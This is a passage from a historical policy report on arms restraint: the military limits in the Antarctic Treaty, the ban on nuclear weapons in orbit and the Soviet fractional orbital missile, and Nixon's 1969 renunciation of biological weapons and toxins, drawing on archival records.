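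Argentina and Chile saw their sectors as national territory, and American planners considered the peninsula the most strategically important part of Antarctica. In 1952 an Argentine naval party at Hope Bay, on the peninsula, fired over the heads of a British group trying to land. At least for Argentina, then, a garrison on the peninsula was a weapon worth having, because it could support a claim against a rival. Americas Quarterly reports that Argentina and Chile wanted a treaty of only ten years. They got one with no end date, although after thirty years any party with a vote could call a conference to review it.

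Britain, Argentina and Chile had promised one another since 1949 not to send warships south beyond routine movements, so they had already accepted some of the treaty's restraints and gave up less by signing it. The treaty also permits military staff for peaceful work, so Argentina and Chile have continued to run Antarctic bases with their armed forces. They could still maintain a visible presence, but they could not build fortifications or drive a rival out.

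They also had something to gain. According to the CIA's November 1958 report *Implications of Soviet Expansion in Antarctica to the US Position*, a Soviet station near the Drake Passage, between Cape Horn and the Antarctic Peninsula, would have worried both countries.

Australia's position was different because Soviet expeditions had already set up stations on land it claimed. Its ambassador, Percy Spender, told American officials in 1955 that his country could not risk having a place within aircraft range in hostile hands. The treaty let the Soviets stay but forbade them to build a military base. Militarily, Australia was probably the clearest winner, but it sacrificed some sovereignty. It gave up the right to exclude the Soviets, which it had no means of enforcing, and had to accept foreign stations and inspectors across its sector.

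The sharpest argument was over nuclear explosions. India had proposed a ban in February 1956. *Cold Calculations*, a study of how Antarctica became free of nuclear weapons, notes that nobody had planned any tests there, but that India took the preparations for the Geophysical Year as a sign of military interest. In Chile a retired colonel warned that tests would contaminate the whole country. At the conference Australia and Argentina proposed to allow non-military explosions after notice and consultation. Phleger, in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, reported that the Soviet Union wanted to remove this exception and ban all nuclear explosions, partly because the exception would complicate inspection. The outright ban prevailed. The United States was then studying nuclear explosions for digging harbours and canals, so it gave up a small option, though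 it had no plan to use it in Antarctica.

### Inspectors and satellite dishes

Eisenhower expected inspection to be a very tough problem, but parties began inspecting one another's stations in 1963 and have continued since. Their reports have mostly concerned waste, fuel storage, safety and paperwork, and none has established a breach of the military ban. This is good evidence that nobody has built a fort or a missile site, which an observer could hardly miss, but much weaker evidence about equipment with both civilian and military uses.

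Officials knew about such equipment before they signed. A CIA (1959) paper listed scientific reasons for mapping Antarctica, along with tracking satellites in polar orbit and long-range military preparedness. Satellites have since made the continent more useful, because one in polar orbit passes near the South Pole on every circuit, about fourteen times a day. An antenna there can collect the satellite's data far more often than one near the equator.

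Russia and China have installed ground equipment at Antarctic stations for their satellite navigation systems, GLONASS and BeiDou, which guide weapons as well as civilian vessels. China also opened a fifth station, Qinling, on the Ross Sea in February 2024. Some Western analysts fear that its antennas could intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand, while China describes the station as scientific. Norwegian critics have made a similar complaint about their own country's commercial satellite station at the Troll base, arguing that armed forces use some of the data that pass through it.

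An inspector can photograph an antenna and ask what it does, but cannot tell by looking who will receive its data next week. It is also unclear whether military use of the data would break the treaty. The ban on "measures of a military nature" plainly covers a radar that aims missiles, but much less clearly covers a weather reading that a navy downloads along with everyone else. *Separability*, as this report uses the term, is therefore low for antennas, though it is high for forts.

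No party has tried to reopen the military clause. The right to call a review conference has existed since 1991, but nobody has used it. American policy has also stayed close to the original bargain. Polar Journal notes that the 2024 presidential memorandum on Antarctica, NSM-23, makes the State Department and two civilian science agencies responsible and does not mention the Defense Department.

### Useless, or only expensive?

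By most of the six tests for whether a state gave up anything of value, the superpowers gave up little. Neither had a weapons programme for Antarctica. The US Navy had sent about 4,700 men there in 1946 and 1947 on an exercise in polar operations that the treaty would have forbidden, but it could train in the Arctic instead. The United States kept what it valued more, which was access to the whole continent, the use of its navy for supply, and the basis for a future claim. Dobransky thinks American policy was a way to postpone a claim until the country knew which areas were worth having. Quarles wanted the claims prepared and ready to proclaim.

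That hedge concerned territory rather than weapons. The treaty has no ordinary right of withdrawal. A state can leave only if an agreed amendment fails to come into force within two years, and its departure takes effect two years after it gives notice. The Joint Chiefs later wanted a much easier way out of SALT. A government that accepts such a difficult exit probably thinks it is unlikely ever to want the weapon.

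The reasons states did not want weapons in Antarctica are harder to identify. The continent was a poor location for some military purposes. A missile on the Antarctic coast would have been nearly 14,000 kilometres from Moscow, compared with about 9,000 kilometres for one in Kansas, and cheaper transport would not have changed that. For other purposes, the obstacle was expense. American planners required each station to hold two years' supplies in case a relief expedition failed. A Soviet airfield facing the Drake Passage or Australia might have been worth having if it had cost no more than one in Siberia.

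Where expense was the obstacle to military use of Antarctica, the option still had some value, because icebreakers, aircraft and generators improve and a rival's fears can make a bad base useful as a threat. Dulles made this point by comparing Antarctica with Alaska, and concluded that the United States should close the option for both sides while neither wanted to use it. So far Antarctica has become more valuable mainly as a site for satellite dishes. States can run these under the treaty's exception for peaceful work, so none has yet had to choose between the treaty and something its military wants.

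## The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

Antarctica was a poor place for a military base, but orbit looked more promising because a satellite can fly over a rival's territory without permission. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, officers and engineers in both superpowers studied keeping nuclear bombs in space. In 1963 the two governments promised not to do so, and in 1967 they put the promise into the Outer Space Treaty.

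### How a bomb in orbit would work

A bomb released from a satellite travels alongside it at about 17,000 miles an hour until a rocket slows the bomb enough to drop into the atmosphere. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy (Buono, 2025), a Rand Corporation study for Congress found that bringing a warhead straight down on its target would take a prohibitive amount of propulsion. The task became reasonable if the warhead could come down gradually over several thousand miles.

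The attacker also has to wait for the satellite to come within reach of the target. A satellite a few hundred miles up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. The Earth turns some 23 degrees beneath it in that time, so each circuit crosses the equator roughly 1,600 miles west of the one before. If a satellite comes within reach of a certain air base on four of its sixteen daily circuits, for five minutes each time, it can attack that base for only twenty minutes a day. Keeping one satellite within reach at every moment would then take at least 72 of them. A crew can launch a single missile from a silo at any moment and hit the same base about half an hour later.

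Weapons in orbit are also less accurate, because at orbital speed, firing the braking rocket one second late moves the point of impact by nearly five miles. The order to fire has to reach the satellite by radio, and an enemy may try to jam or forge the signal. Technicians can replace a faulty part in a silo, but nobody in the 1960s could repair a satellite in orbit. A failed launch might drop a warhead on friendly ground, and satellites in low orbits eventually fall back to Earth. In 1978 a Soviet satellite, Kosmos 954, scattered pieces of its nuclear reactor across northern Canada. An enemy can also calculate a satellite's path in advance and have an interceptor waiting.

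The idea still had serious defenders. Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, blamed the public outcry against orbital bombs on "intellectual laziness". He thought they might strengthen deterrence by making the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, less sure that a surprise attack would succeed. A *Los Angeles Times* writer argued that a government with weapons safe in space could take its time over a false alarm instead of firing in haste. Both arguments apply at least as well to missile submarines, which the United States began sending on patrol in 1960 and are much harder to find than satellites.

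### Interest after Sputnik, and Kennedy's review

In 1958 the Air Force generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt pressed the Pentagon to begin research on orbital bombing, partly because the Soviet Union might do the same. Donald Quarles, then deputy defense secretary, refused and told the Air Force to leave the subject out of its plans. But President Eisenhower allowed preliminary research. Rand studied orbital bombing for two years, and the Air Force's missile division ran studies with titles such as "Strategic Orbital System". Buono reports that no American system got past the design stage.

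Soviet boasts kept attention on the possibility of nuclear weapons in orbit. After two cosmonauts orbited the Earth in 1961, Khrushchev said that his country could replace them with "other loads" and direct these to any place on Earth. In a 1962 estimate, the CIA judged that orbital weapons would compare badly with ordinary missiles until the end of the decade, but that Moscow might launch one for propaganda.

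Eisenhower had proposed a ban in 1960, on condition that the United Nations could verify it. That condition became a problem once the United States had spy satellites it wanted to keep secret. In May 1962 President Kennedy ordered a review of American positions on space and stressed the importance of satellite reconnaissance (the order is reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Action Memorandums*). The committee formed under the order first advised him to oppose a separate ban on orbital weapons because it would lack inspection. But its members did not want inspectors near American spacecraft, and they doubted that inspection would find a small warhead, according to Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*.

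Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case, and told the committee to study a ban that each side would police with its own intelligence. According to Buono, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a ban would hamper military space programmes, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and let the Soviets develop an orbital weapon in secret without fear that the United States would overtake them. The chiefs also thought that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles launched from land and submarines.

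Kennedy overruled them on 2 October 1962. When an American official approached the Soviets two weeks later, in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, they demanded the removal of American bases abroad in exchange.

The crisis made both governments more willing to reach agreements. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of demands for inspection. Garthoff replied that Washington would not insist on inspection. Porteous credits this conversation with opening the way to a ban, which the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon offered publicly. Garthoff was passing on a decision that Kennedy had made a year earlier, but Moscow apparently had not known of it.

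### Resolution 1884 and Article IV

Senior American officials met on 8 October 1963 to settle the terms of the ban. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records General Barksdale Hamlett, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, as saying that they had wished to reserve the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit, and so preferred to ban "weapons of mass destruction" rather than "nuclear weapons". Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, understood that the purpose was to allow orbiting defences against missiles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting describes the aim as allowing nuclear weapons for use against satellites.

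Nobody at the meeting defended the idea strongly. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, said that no one had a clear idea why the option was needed. Wiesner pointed out that no definition could distinguish twenty small defensive warheads from one large warhead when either could destroy a city. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that if the United States could not agree that the phrase covered all nuclear weapons, "we had better not go into the arrangement at all", and Hamlett conceded the point.

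In 1962 the chiefs had objected to a ban without inspection, but now they opposed accepting inspection in this case. That makes it hard to treat their earlier objection as a matter of principle. They may have cared more about protecting American satellites than about catching Soviet bombs.

Kennedy wanted a United Nations resolution instead of a treaty, partly to avoid trouble in Congress. A resolution is not binding, so it needed no withdrawal clause. Officials planned instead to leave a basis in the public record for reopening the question, according to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*. This made the promise easier to make, because a government that later wanted orbital weapons would have broken no law by building them.

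The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October 1963, calling on all states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty turned almost the same words into a binding rule. The treaty came into force in October 1967, and a party can leave on one year's notice. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, the article also prohibits military bases and weapons tests, a ban modeled on the Antarctic Treaty. Elsewhere in space, a satellite armed with conventional explosives is legal, and so is a nuclear missile that passes through on its way to a target.

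### What the promise required in 1963

The United States gave up little under the ban. It had studied orbital weapons but had no programme to build them, and its land-based missiles and submarines already threatened the same targets. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, had said publicly in September 1962 that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was not a rational military strategy for the foreseeable future. His administration wanted to look peaceful, but the Pentagon's private records are consistent with his statement. Even the Joint Chiefs, who worried about what orbital weapons might become, described no mission that required one.

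The United States refused to give up spy satellites. In 1962 the State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* listed as a condition of American policy that they not be banned. The Soviet Union had long called spying from above a violation of its sovereignty, but by October 1963 it tacitly accepted the satellites, probably because it was launching its own. Buono regards this acceptance as the biggest prize of the negotiations. If he is right, the United States gave up a weapon it did not want in return for Soviet tolerance of its spy satellites.

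The United States also hedged. Under a 1963 policy paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, it would keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit only as long as the Soviet Union did. It also built nuclear-armed missiles to destroy hostile satellites. Program 505 could reach targets only up to 200 nautical miles high and needed five hours to respond, while Program 437 needed 36 hours of tracking before a launch. Program 922 would have inspected satellites at close range, perhaps with detectors for nuclear material, but it lost its funding and never flew. These hedges were meant to counter Soviet bombs rather than to bring back American ones, which suggests that the Pentagon feared the weapon more than it wanted it.

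The best argument that the ban changed something is that it may have prevented a race driven by mutual fear, even though states gave up little by agreeing to it. Buono disagrees with those who dismiss the ban as empty. He notes that some officials considered orbiting warheads feasible in the near term, and that the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected each side's space weapons to provoke countermeasures from the other. LeMay and Putt had argued for starting an American bomb because the Soviets might build one. Nobody can show that this race would have happened, and expense alone might have prevented it.

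### The Soviet missile that flew part of an orbit

When Gromyko offered a ban on bombs in orbit, Soviet engineers were designing missiles that it would not cover, because they would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit. Buono dates the first of three competing designs to March 1961. Vladimir Chelomei proposed a modified missile that would fly a near-orbital path, and in April 1962 the bureau of Sergei Korolev, who had built the rocket that launched Sputnik, began work on the 100-ton GR-1. Moscow dropped both in 1965 in favour of Mikhail Yangel's R-36-O, which weighed 180 tons and carried a warhead of two to three megatons.

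American officials called this a *fractional orbital bombardment system*, or FOBS. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced it on 3 November 1967, three and a half weeks after the Outer Space Treaty came into force. *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), a transcript from the LBJ Library, explains how it worked. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls in an arc, while a fractional orbital missile enters an orbit only about 100 miles up. About 500 miles and three minutes from the target, a rocket slows the warhead and drops it out of orbit. Until then, nobody on the ground can tell where it will land.

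This path had two advantages. The United States watched for missiles with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars in Alaska, Greenland and England that faced north and gave about fifteen minutes' warning. These radars would detect a missile in low orbit late, because the curve of the Earth hides low objects until they are close. The missile could also approach from the south, which the radars did not cover, because an orbiting missile has no fixed limit on its range.

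McNamara thought the target was the American bomber force, because bombers on alert could take off with fifteen minutes of warning but not with three. Cities cannot move, so an ordinary missile would work just as well against them. Reaching orbit took extra power, which left less capacity for the warhead, and the missile was too inaccurate to destroy American missiles in their silos. McNamara said the United States had examined the same weapon some years earlier and decided it did not need one. It had instead developed radars that could detect missiles over the horizon, and he expected these to restore the fifteen minutes of warning.

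Even experts found the tests hard to interpret. The *New York Times* counted nine launches between September 1966 and October 1967. The first two apparently exploded in orbit. The other seven took off from Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and landed in the Soviet Union just before completing one orbit. Two weeks before McNamara's announcement, a memorandum to Edward Welsh, the head of the White House's space council staff, concluded that the flights were most likely rehearsals for bringing a spacecraft home from the Moon. Its author noted that a rocket launched due east, as in the tests, could not hit the United States, and that a weapon would need a more powerful rocket.

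### McNamara's reading of the treaty

A reporter asked McNamara whether the two countries had agreed to keep weapons out of space. He answered that the Soviets had agreed not to put warheads "in full orbit", so a fractional orbit was not a violation. Article IV does not contain the words "full orbit".

Welsh wrote to the White House the next day to disagree. He argued that a spacecraft is in orbit once it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down early. He accepted that the tests were legal, but only because nobody thought the missiles carried warheads. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff agreed that the lack of a warhead was the main reason the tests were legal. But he thought the negotiators had meant to ban bombs that circled the Earth in peacetime as a threat, not missiles that would carry warheads only in war. He also advised against emphasizing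 the difference between partial and full orbits, because the Soviet missile could clearly complete several orbits. If it did so in a test without a warhead, Washington would struggle to explain why the test was illegal.

The State Department nevertheless adopted the broader defence. In a cable to all embassies, preserved in the same LBJ Library file, it told diplomats that even a test with a live warhead would be legal if the missile did not complete an orbit. It added that the treaty would not stop the United States from deploying such a missile.

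Senator Henry Jackson was less satisfied and alleged a "good-faith violation" of a treaty meant to keep terror weapons out of space, according to Marder (1967), who reported the dispute for the *Washington Post*. Some diplomats were surprised that McNamara had conceded a point that the Russians should have had to prove. Marder's sources thought that the administration wanted to avoid a quarrel that might endanger talks on limiting missiles. They also noticed that the ban could do little in practice, because the Soviets had no reason to attach a nuclear warhead before a war, and the treaty would hardly matter once a war had begun. The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Weapons and Outer Space*, a student editorial of early 1968, concluded that the agreement was already crumbling.

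The missile remained legal because Article IV does not define an orbit, and because it prohibits placing weapons in orbit but not developing or testing a system that could do so. American officials had seen the gap. In a paper written after December 1965 and later released by NRO, the agency that ran US spy satellites, they expected Moscow to argue that Resolution 1884 allowed states to build orbital rockets and supply them to their armed forces. There is no good evidence that Soviet negotiators chose the wording to protect the R-36-O. But the wording allowed the only orbital weapon that either government later built, so the ban did not require either of them to cancel a weapon.

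### Retirement and return

The Soviet Union flew about two dozen tests of its fractional orbital missiles and, from 1969, kept up to eighteen of them in silos at Tyuratam. They were a small, specialised force compared with the country's ordinary intercontinental missiles, which had about 1,400 launchers in 1979. The fractional missiles soon lost their purpose for two reasons. In the early 1970s the United States put up satellites that could detect a launch by its heat, whichever way the missile went. By then, Soviet submarines off the American coast could also strike bomber bases at short notice.

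In 1979 SALT II banned fractional orbital missiles by name. It required the Soviet Union to dismantle twelve of its eighteen launchers for them and let it convert the other six for testing other missiles. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the Soviet Union retired the force in 1983 anyway. START repeated the ban in 1991, when the missiles were already obsolete.

START expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, did not contain the ban. By the time New START expired in February 2026, no treaty between the two countries prohibited the weapon, and China had never accepted such a prohibition.

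The missile had meanwhile become more useful again. After leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the United States placed interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop missiles arriving over the north. Missiles coming from the south could avoid them. In March 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented the Sarmat, a heavy missile, with a video. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* describes the video, in which the missile appeared to take an orbital path the long way round the globe.

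In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a similar system that summer. The Pentagon later said that a missile launched on 27 July had carried a hypersonic glide vehicle, a warhead carrier that steers through the atmosphere, about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes. China said that it had been testing a reusable spacecraft. If the American account is right, the test did not violate the ban as Washington interpreted it in 1967. The test shows that the exception for partial orbits was valuable as an option for later use, and China, Russia and the United States had all kept that option.

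### A nuclear weapon against satellites

Article IV has faced a harder test since February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites but had not yet deployed it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the charge publicly, and Putin denied it. Unlike a fractional orbital missile, a nuclear weapon stationed in space would plainly break the treaty.

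A nuclear weapon in orbit is militarily attractive because it could disable satellites, and few satellites existed when the treaty was written. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Porteous reports that it damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. About 90 percent of today's satellites fly in low orbits, and commercial operators have mostly given up expensive protection against radiation. A study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency found that one small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable every unprotected satellite in low orbit within weeks or months.

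Such an attack would hurt some countries much more than others. In *Apes on a Treadmill in Space*, written before the Russian allegation, Koplow (2021) argues that the United States depends on satellites far more than Russia or China does, so an exchange of attacks in space would leave it worse off. A weapon that ruins low orbit for everyone could be useful to Russia in a war it was losing. But using it would also wreck Russia's own satellites and those of China, its most important partner, so the weapon may be more useful as a threat.

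In 1963 the Joint Chiefs tried to keep open the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit, perhaps for use against satellites, but could not explain why they needed it. Sixty years later Russia stands accused of wanting something similar. The chiefs were right that the option might gain value, although Russia may be the main beneficiary. Russia still has a partial substitute, because a missile fired from the ground can explode a warhead in space, as in the Starfish Prime test. A weapon already in orbit could strike with less warning and would not look like the start of a missile attack on cities. Russia would have to decide whether that advantage is worth breaking a treaty, a question Soviet planners did not face in 1967.

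The evidence for the Russian programme comes almost entirely from American intelligence, most of it secret. Porteous describes the development as a violation. But under the American interpretation of 1967, developing or testing an orbital weapon without a nuclear warhead is legal, and Russia would break Article IV only if it put one with a nuclear warhead in orbit.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said the text should have covered weapons of every kind in space, a position it and China had long held. Russia could have vetoed the resolution to keep open the option of putting nuclear weapons in orbit, since a state with no such plans would have lost little by accepting the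 call. But it may also have been refusing to let the United States set the terms, or responding to an accusation it considered false.

The Outer Space Treaty remained in force in 2026 but offers no way to settle the dispute. Its right of inspection covers installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies but not satellites around the Earth. Porteous argues that the obstacles are now political, because sensors have improved and satellites can approach one another safely. She may be too optimistic about the sensors, because radiation weakens with the square of the distance. An inspecting satellite would have to come very close, and no country has agreed to let a rival do that.

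## The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up US biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same. The United States had worked for a quarter of a century on these weapons, which use living organisms to make people, animals or crops ill, and had a factory ready to make more. By contrast, the superpowers had no military bases in Antarctica or bombs in orbit when they renounced them.

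### A working arsenal

The American programme began during the Second World War at an Army airfield in Frederick, Maryland, which later became Fort Detrick. In 1944 Britain asked for half a million germ bombs to retaliate with if Germany used such weapons first, but the war ended before the factory meant to make them was ready. Work continued after the war, partly out of bureaucratic momentum and partly for fear of a covert attack, and in 1953 the United States built a new plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. By the late 1960s the Army was storing refrigerated munitions there, loaded with both lethal agents and *incapacitants*, which make people ill but seldom kill them. This account comes from *Biological warfare* (2000), a review in Issues in Science and Technology by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker of Ed Regis's history of the programme.

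Tucker calls the arsenal large, but officials at the time called it small. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stockpiles came to pounds, not tons. Wheeler seems to have left out anti-crop weapons, since the staff of the National Security Council said that replacing the decayed stock of just one of them took 16 tons a year. Because the agents decay, a government gains little from a huge stock if it can quickly make more. Wheeler said that Pine Bluff could go into production in 30 days, and he put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year.

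### The review

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects many of the papers behind the decision. They begin on 30 April 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review because he expected criticism of chemical and biological weapons to grow. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas in Utah had killed 3,000 sheep. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study on 28 May.

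The President's Science Advisory Committee had finished its own study by the end of the summer. It recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological weapons, stop buying material for them and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the advice in a letter to Kissinger on 22 October. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use.

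The scientists' military objection was mostly about delay. DuBridge later told Nixon that an infection might take two weeks to appear and the United States might then need another two weeks to retaliate. Nobody knew how far a disease would spread or whether it would start an epidemic.

The Pentagon was slower and more divided. Officials there wrote one paper for keeping the weapons and another for giving them up. Kissinger had to extend the study's deadline to 5 October, according to the State Department's document guide, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. By the end of the month Laird's office had recommended keeping only defensive research, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed.

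Kissinger's staff wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They argued that the effects were hard to predict or confine, that the weapons would add little to an all-out nuclear war, and that retaliation would come too late to achieve anything. Keeping a full capability would also mean expanding the existing programme, and the staff called the political consequences unacceptable.

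At a National Security Council meeting that Kissinger chaired on 30 October 1969, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the chiefs, admitted that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents (*NSC Review Group Meeting*, 1969). But he described two situations in which biological weapons might matter. American troops could use incapacitants to weaken an island's defenders before attacking. And if a strict treaty limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing similar of its own.

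The others were not persuaded. Vincent McRae of the White House science office said there was little data to show that the weapons would work even on an island. Kissinger asked why anyone would need them after nuclear weapons had come into use. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy said that the population could be prepared.

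Vannoy's best point was that biological weapons had little value because nuclear weapons could substitute for them, and that biological weapons would become more valuable if a treaty made nuclear weapons scarce. Nobody at the meeting pursued this, perhaps because talks on limiting nuclear missiles had not yet begun and few expected them to leave either side short of warheads.

### Wheeler gives way

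The full National Security Council met on 18 November. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes. Wheeler wanted to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent, and said the main value of biological weapons was also deterrence. He argued that they cost little, that having no means to respond would be a catastrophe, and that the United States could not easily verify what its enemies had. He added that if Pine Bluff closed, reopening it would take two to three years. The chiefs therefore wanted to keep both the stockpile and the option to produce more.

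But Wheeler also said that if an enemy used biological weapons, the United States would have to make a massive conventional or nuclear response. If so, an enemy would fear that response whether or not Pine Bluff stayed open. Wheeler warned of escalation, so he presumably worried that a president would hesitate to use nuclear weapons, but he did not explain how biological weapons would solve that problem.

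DuBridge questioned whether the weapons had any value for retaliation. Nixon asked whether a British proposal for a treaty would permit defensive research, and Secretary of State William Rogers thought it could. Wheeler then said that the chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and that they would like a minimal research programme for defence.

Wheeler retreated before Laird had spoken. Laird then said that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the government should renounce them. The day before the meeting, he had told Kissinger by telephone that nobody could support biological warfare. Wheeler probably knew by then that he was alone, so his retreat may have been tactical. Still, the chiefs defended biological weapons for only part of one meeting, which shows that they preferred to fight for chemical weapons. Vannoy had said in October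 that they would fight to keep a lethal chemical capability.

### Why Nixon did it

In his public statement, Nixon said that biological weapons had massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences, and warned that they could cause global epidemics. In private, his officials talked more about nuclear weapons, which already deterred any large attack on the United States.

Laird wanted above all to protect the chemical arsenal. He complained in the meeting that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical weapons too, which he thought necessary for deterrence. Nixon agreed that the government should separate the two. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) ended official use of the phrase "chemical and biological warfare". The order also kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides from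 US promises. Nixon also agreed to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and germs in war, with a statement that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

Tucker thinks the renunciation was partly meant to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War. He doubts Regis's suggestion that the dead sheep influenced Nixon, because a chemical had killed them. But Laird complained that the public did not distinguish between chemical and biological weapons, so the sheep may well have mattered. The plan to protect the chemical arsenal worked less well than Laird hoped. Mauroni thinks Congress failed to treat the two kinds of weapon separately, which set back the modernisation of chemical weapons.

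Nixon also wanted credit. He had told the council that the public relations were very important. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this because he lacked the confidence of the people and of world leaders.

Tucker thinks it plausible that Washington also wanted to persuade other countries that biological weapons were not worth having, because they are cheap and a poor country might use them to offset the American nuclear arsenal. The record supports this only in part. On 30 October Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. But nobody in that discussion, or at the meeting with Nixon, argued that an American renunciation would discourage them. If it did, the United States gained more than almost any other country, since it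 had the most to lose from a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons.

### Lethal and still unwanted

Tucker calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". Secret trials, including a large series over the Pacific in 1964, had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of weather and that an attack could threaten a whole city's population. The agents in the American arsenal could not start a global epidemic, because none spread from person to person. In Tucker's view, the claim that the weapons had little military use was a misleading message intended for foreign audiences.

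But American officials used much the same language in secret. Kissinger's staff called the agents "relatively uncontrollable" and "relatively unreliable" in a top secret paper, and DuBridge told Nixon privately that nobody knew how they would spread. Either the trial results had not reached these officials or the results had not convinced them. Nixon may have exaggerated, especially about epidemics, but he was not saying things his advisers knew to be false.

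The trials measured how many people a biological attack might kill, but Nixon also had to consider whether the weapon would add to what the country could already do. The United States could destroy any Soviet city within about half an hour, so a weapon that killed the same people several days later and with less certainty added almost nothing, however well it worked. Vannoy himself said that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and nobody disputed it. The same trial results would have mattered far more to a state without nuclear weapons.

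Tucker also believes that moral revulsion has helped keep states from using biological weapons. Kissinger asked in October whether the United States would refrain on moral grounds from using them first, even if it could hide the attack. Ronald Spiers of the State Department replied that he could imagine some circumstances for first use, but that nuclear weapons would come into play as well. In this exchange, at least, strategy seems to have counted for more than revulsion.

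### Toxins

Nixon's order did not mention toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. A toxin is not alive and cannot multiply in a victim, so it resembles a chemical weapon. But in 1969 the practical way to make toxins in quantity was to grow the organisms that produce them, much as one would for a biological weapon. The Army had a small stock of toxins. Within weeks the *New York Times* reported that agencies disagreed over whether toxins counted as chemical or biological, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered another study.

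The decision on toxins was harder because the objections to germs applied less to them. A toxin works faster than an infection and cannot cause an epidemic. The Joint Chiefs thought that one toxin, an incapacitant, deserved further research. Vannoy had admitted that the nearest substitute, the existing chemical incapacitant, was not very good, and Kissinger joked in front of Nixon that it would kill anyone who did not have two nurses.

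The chiefs and Laird wanted to keep open some way of making toxins. At a meeting on 29 January 1970, officials reworded two of Nixon's options to leave room for production and stockpiling. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff had advised that the decision should depend on how useful toxins were as chemical weapons and how it would affect international agreements.

In February Nixon also renounced toxins, however they were produced. He accepted a military loss to make the promise clearer, since outsiders could hardly have distinguished a plant that grew organisms for their toxins from one that grew germs for war. This was the clearest sacrifice in the renunciation, because he overruled both his military advisers and the defense secretary who had led the case against germs. But it was still minor, since the country was making toxins only for research and the chiefs had a use in mind for only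 one of them.

### A convention without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone in 1968, leaving chemical weapons for later, and presented a draft in 1969. When American officials discussed it that October, Vannoy said that without on-site inspectors the United States could not determine whether another country could produce the weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. Kissinger added that only an intrusive inspection could show whether a plant was making germs for attack or for defensive research. He asked whether such inspections of American plants would bother Americans, and Spiers said there would be complications.

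Kissinger advised Nixon to support the British draft treaty only in principle, subject to satisfactory verification. Richard Pedersen of the State Department had argued that once the United States had limited itself unilaterally, it could support the treaty for the limits it would place on other countries. Kissinger liked the argument and remarked that other countries might not know that Washington had already made up its mind.

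Until March 1971, the Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. It then accepted the British proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of kinds or in amounts that they cannot justify by protective or other peaceful purposes. They also promise not to make weapons or equipment for delivering such agents or toxins in war. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another may consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

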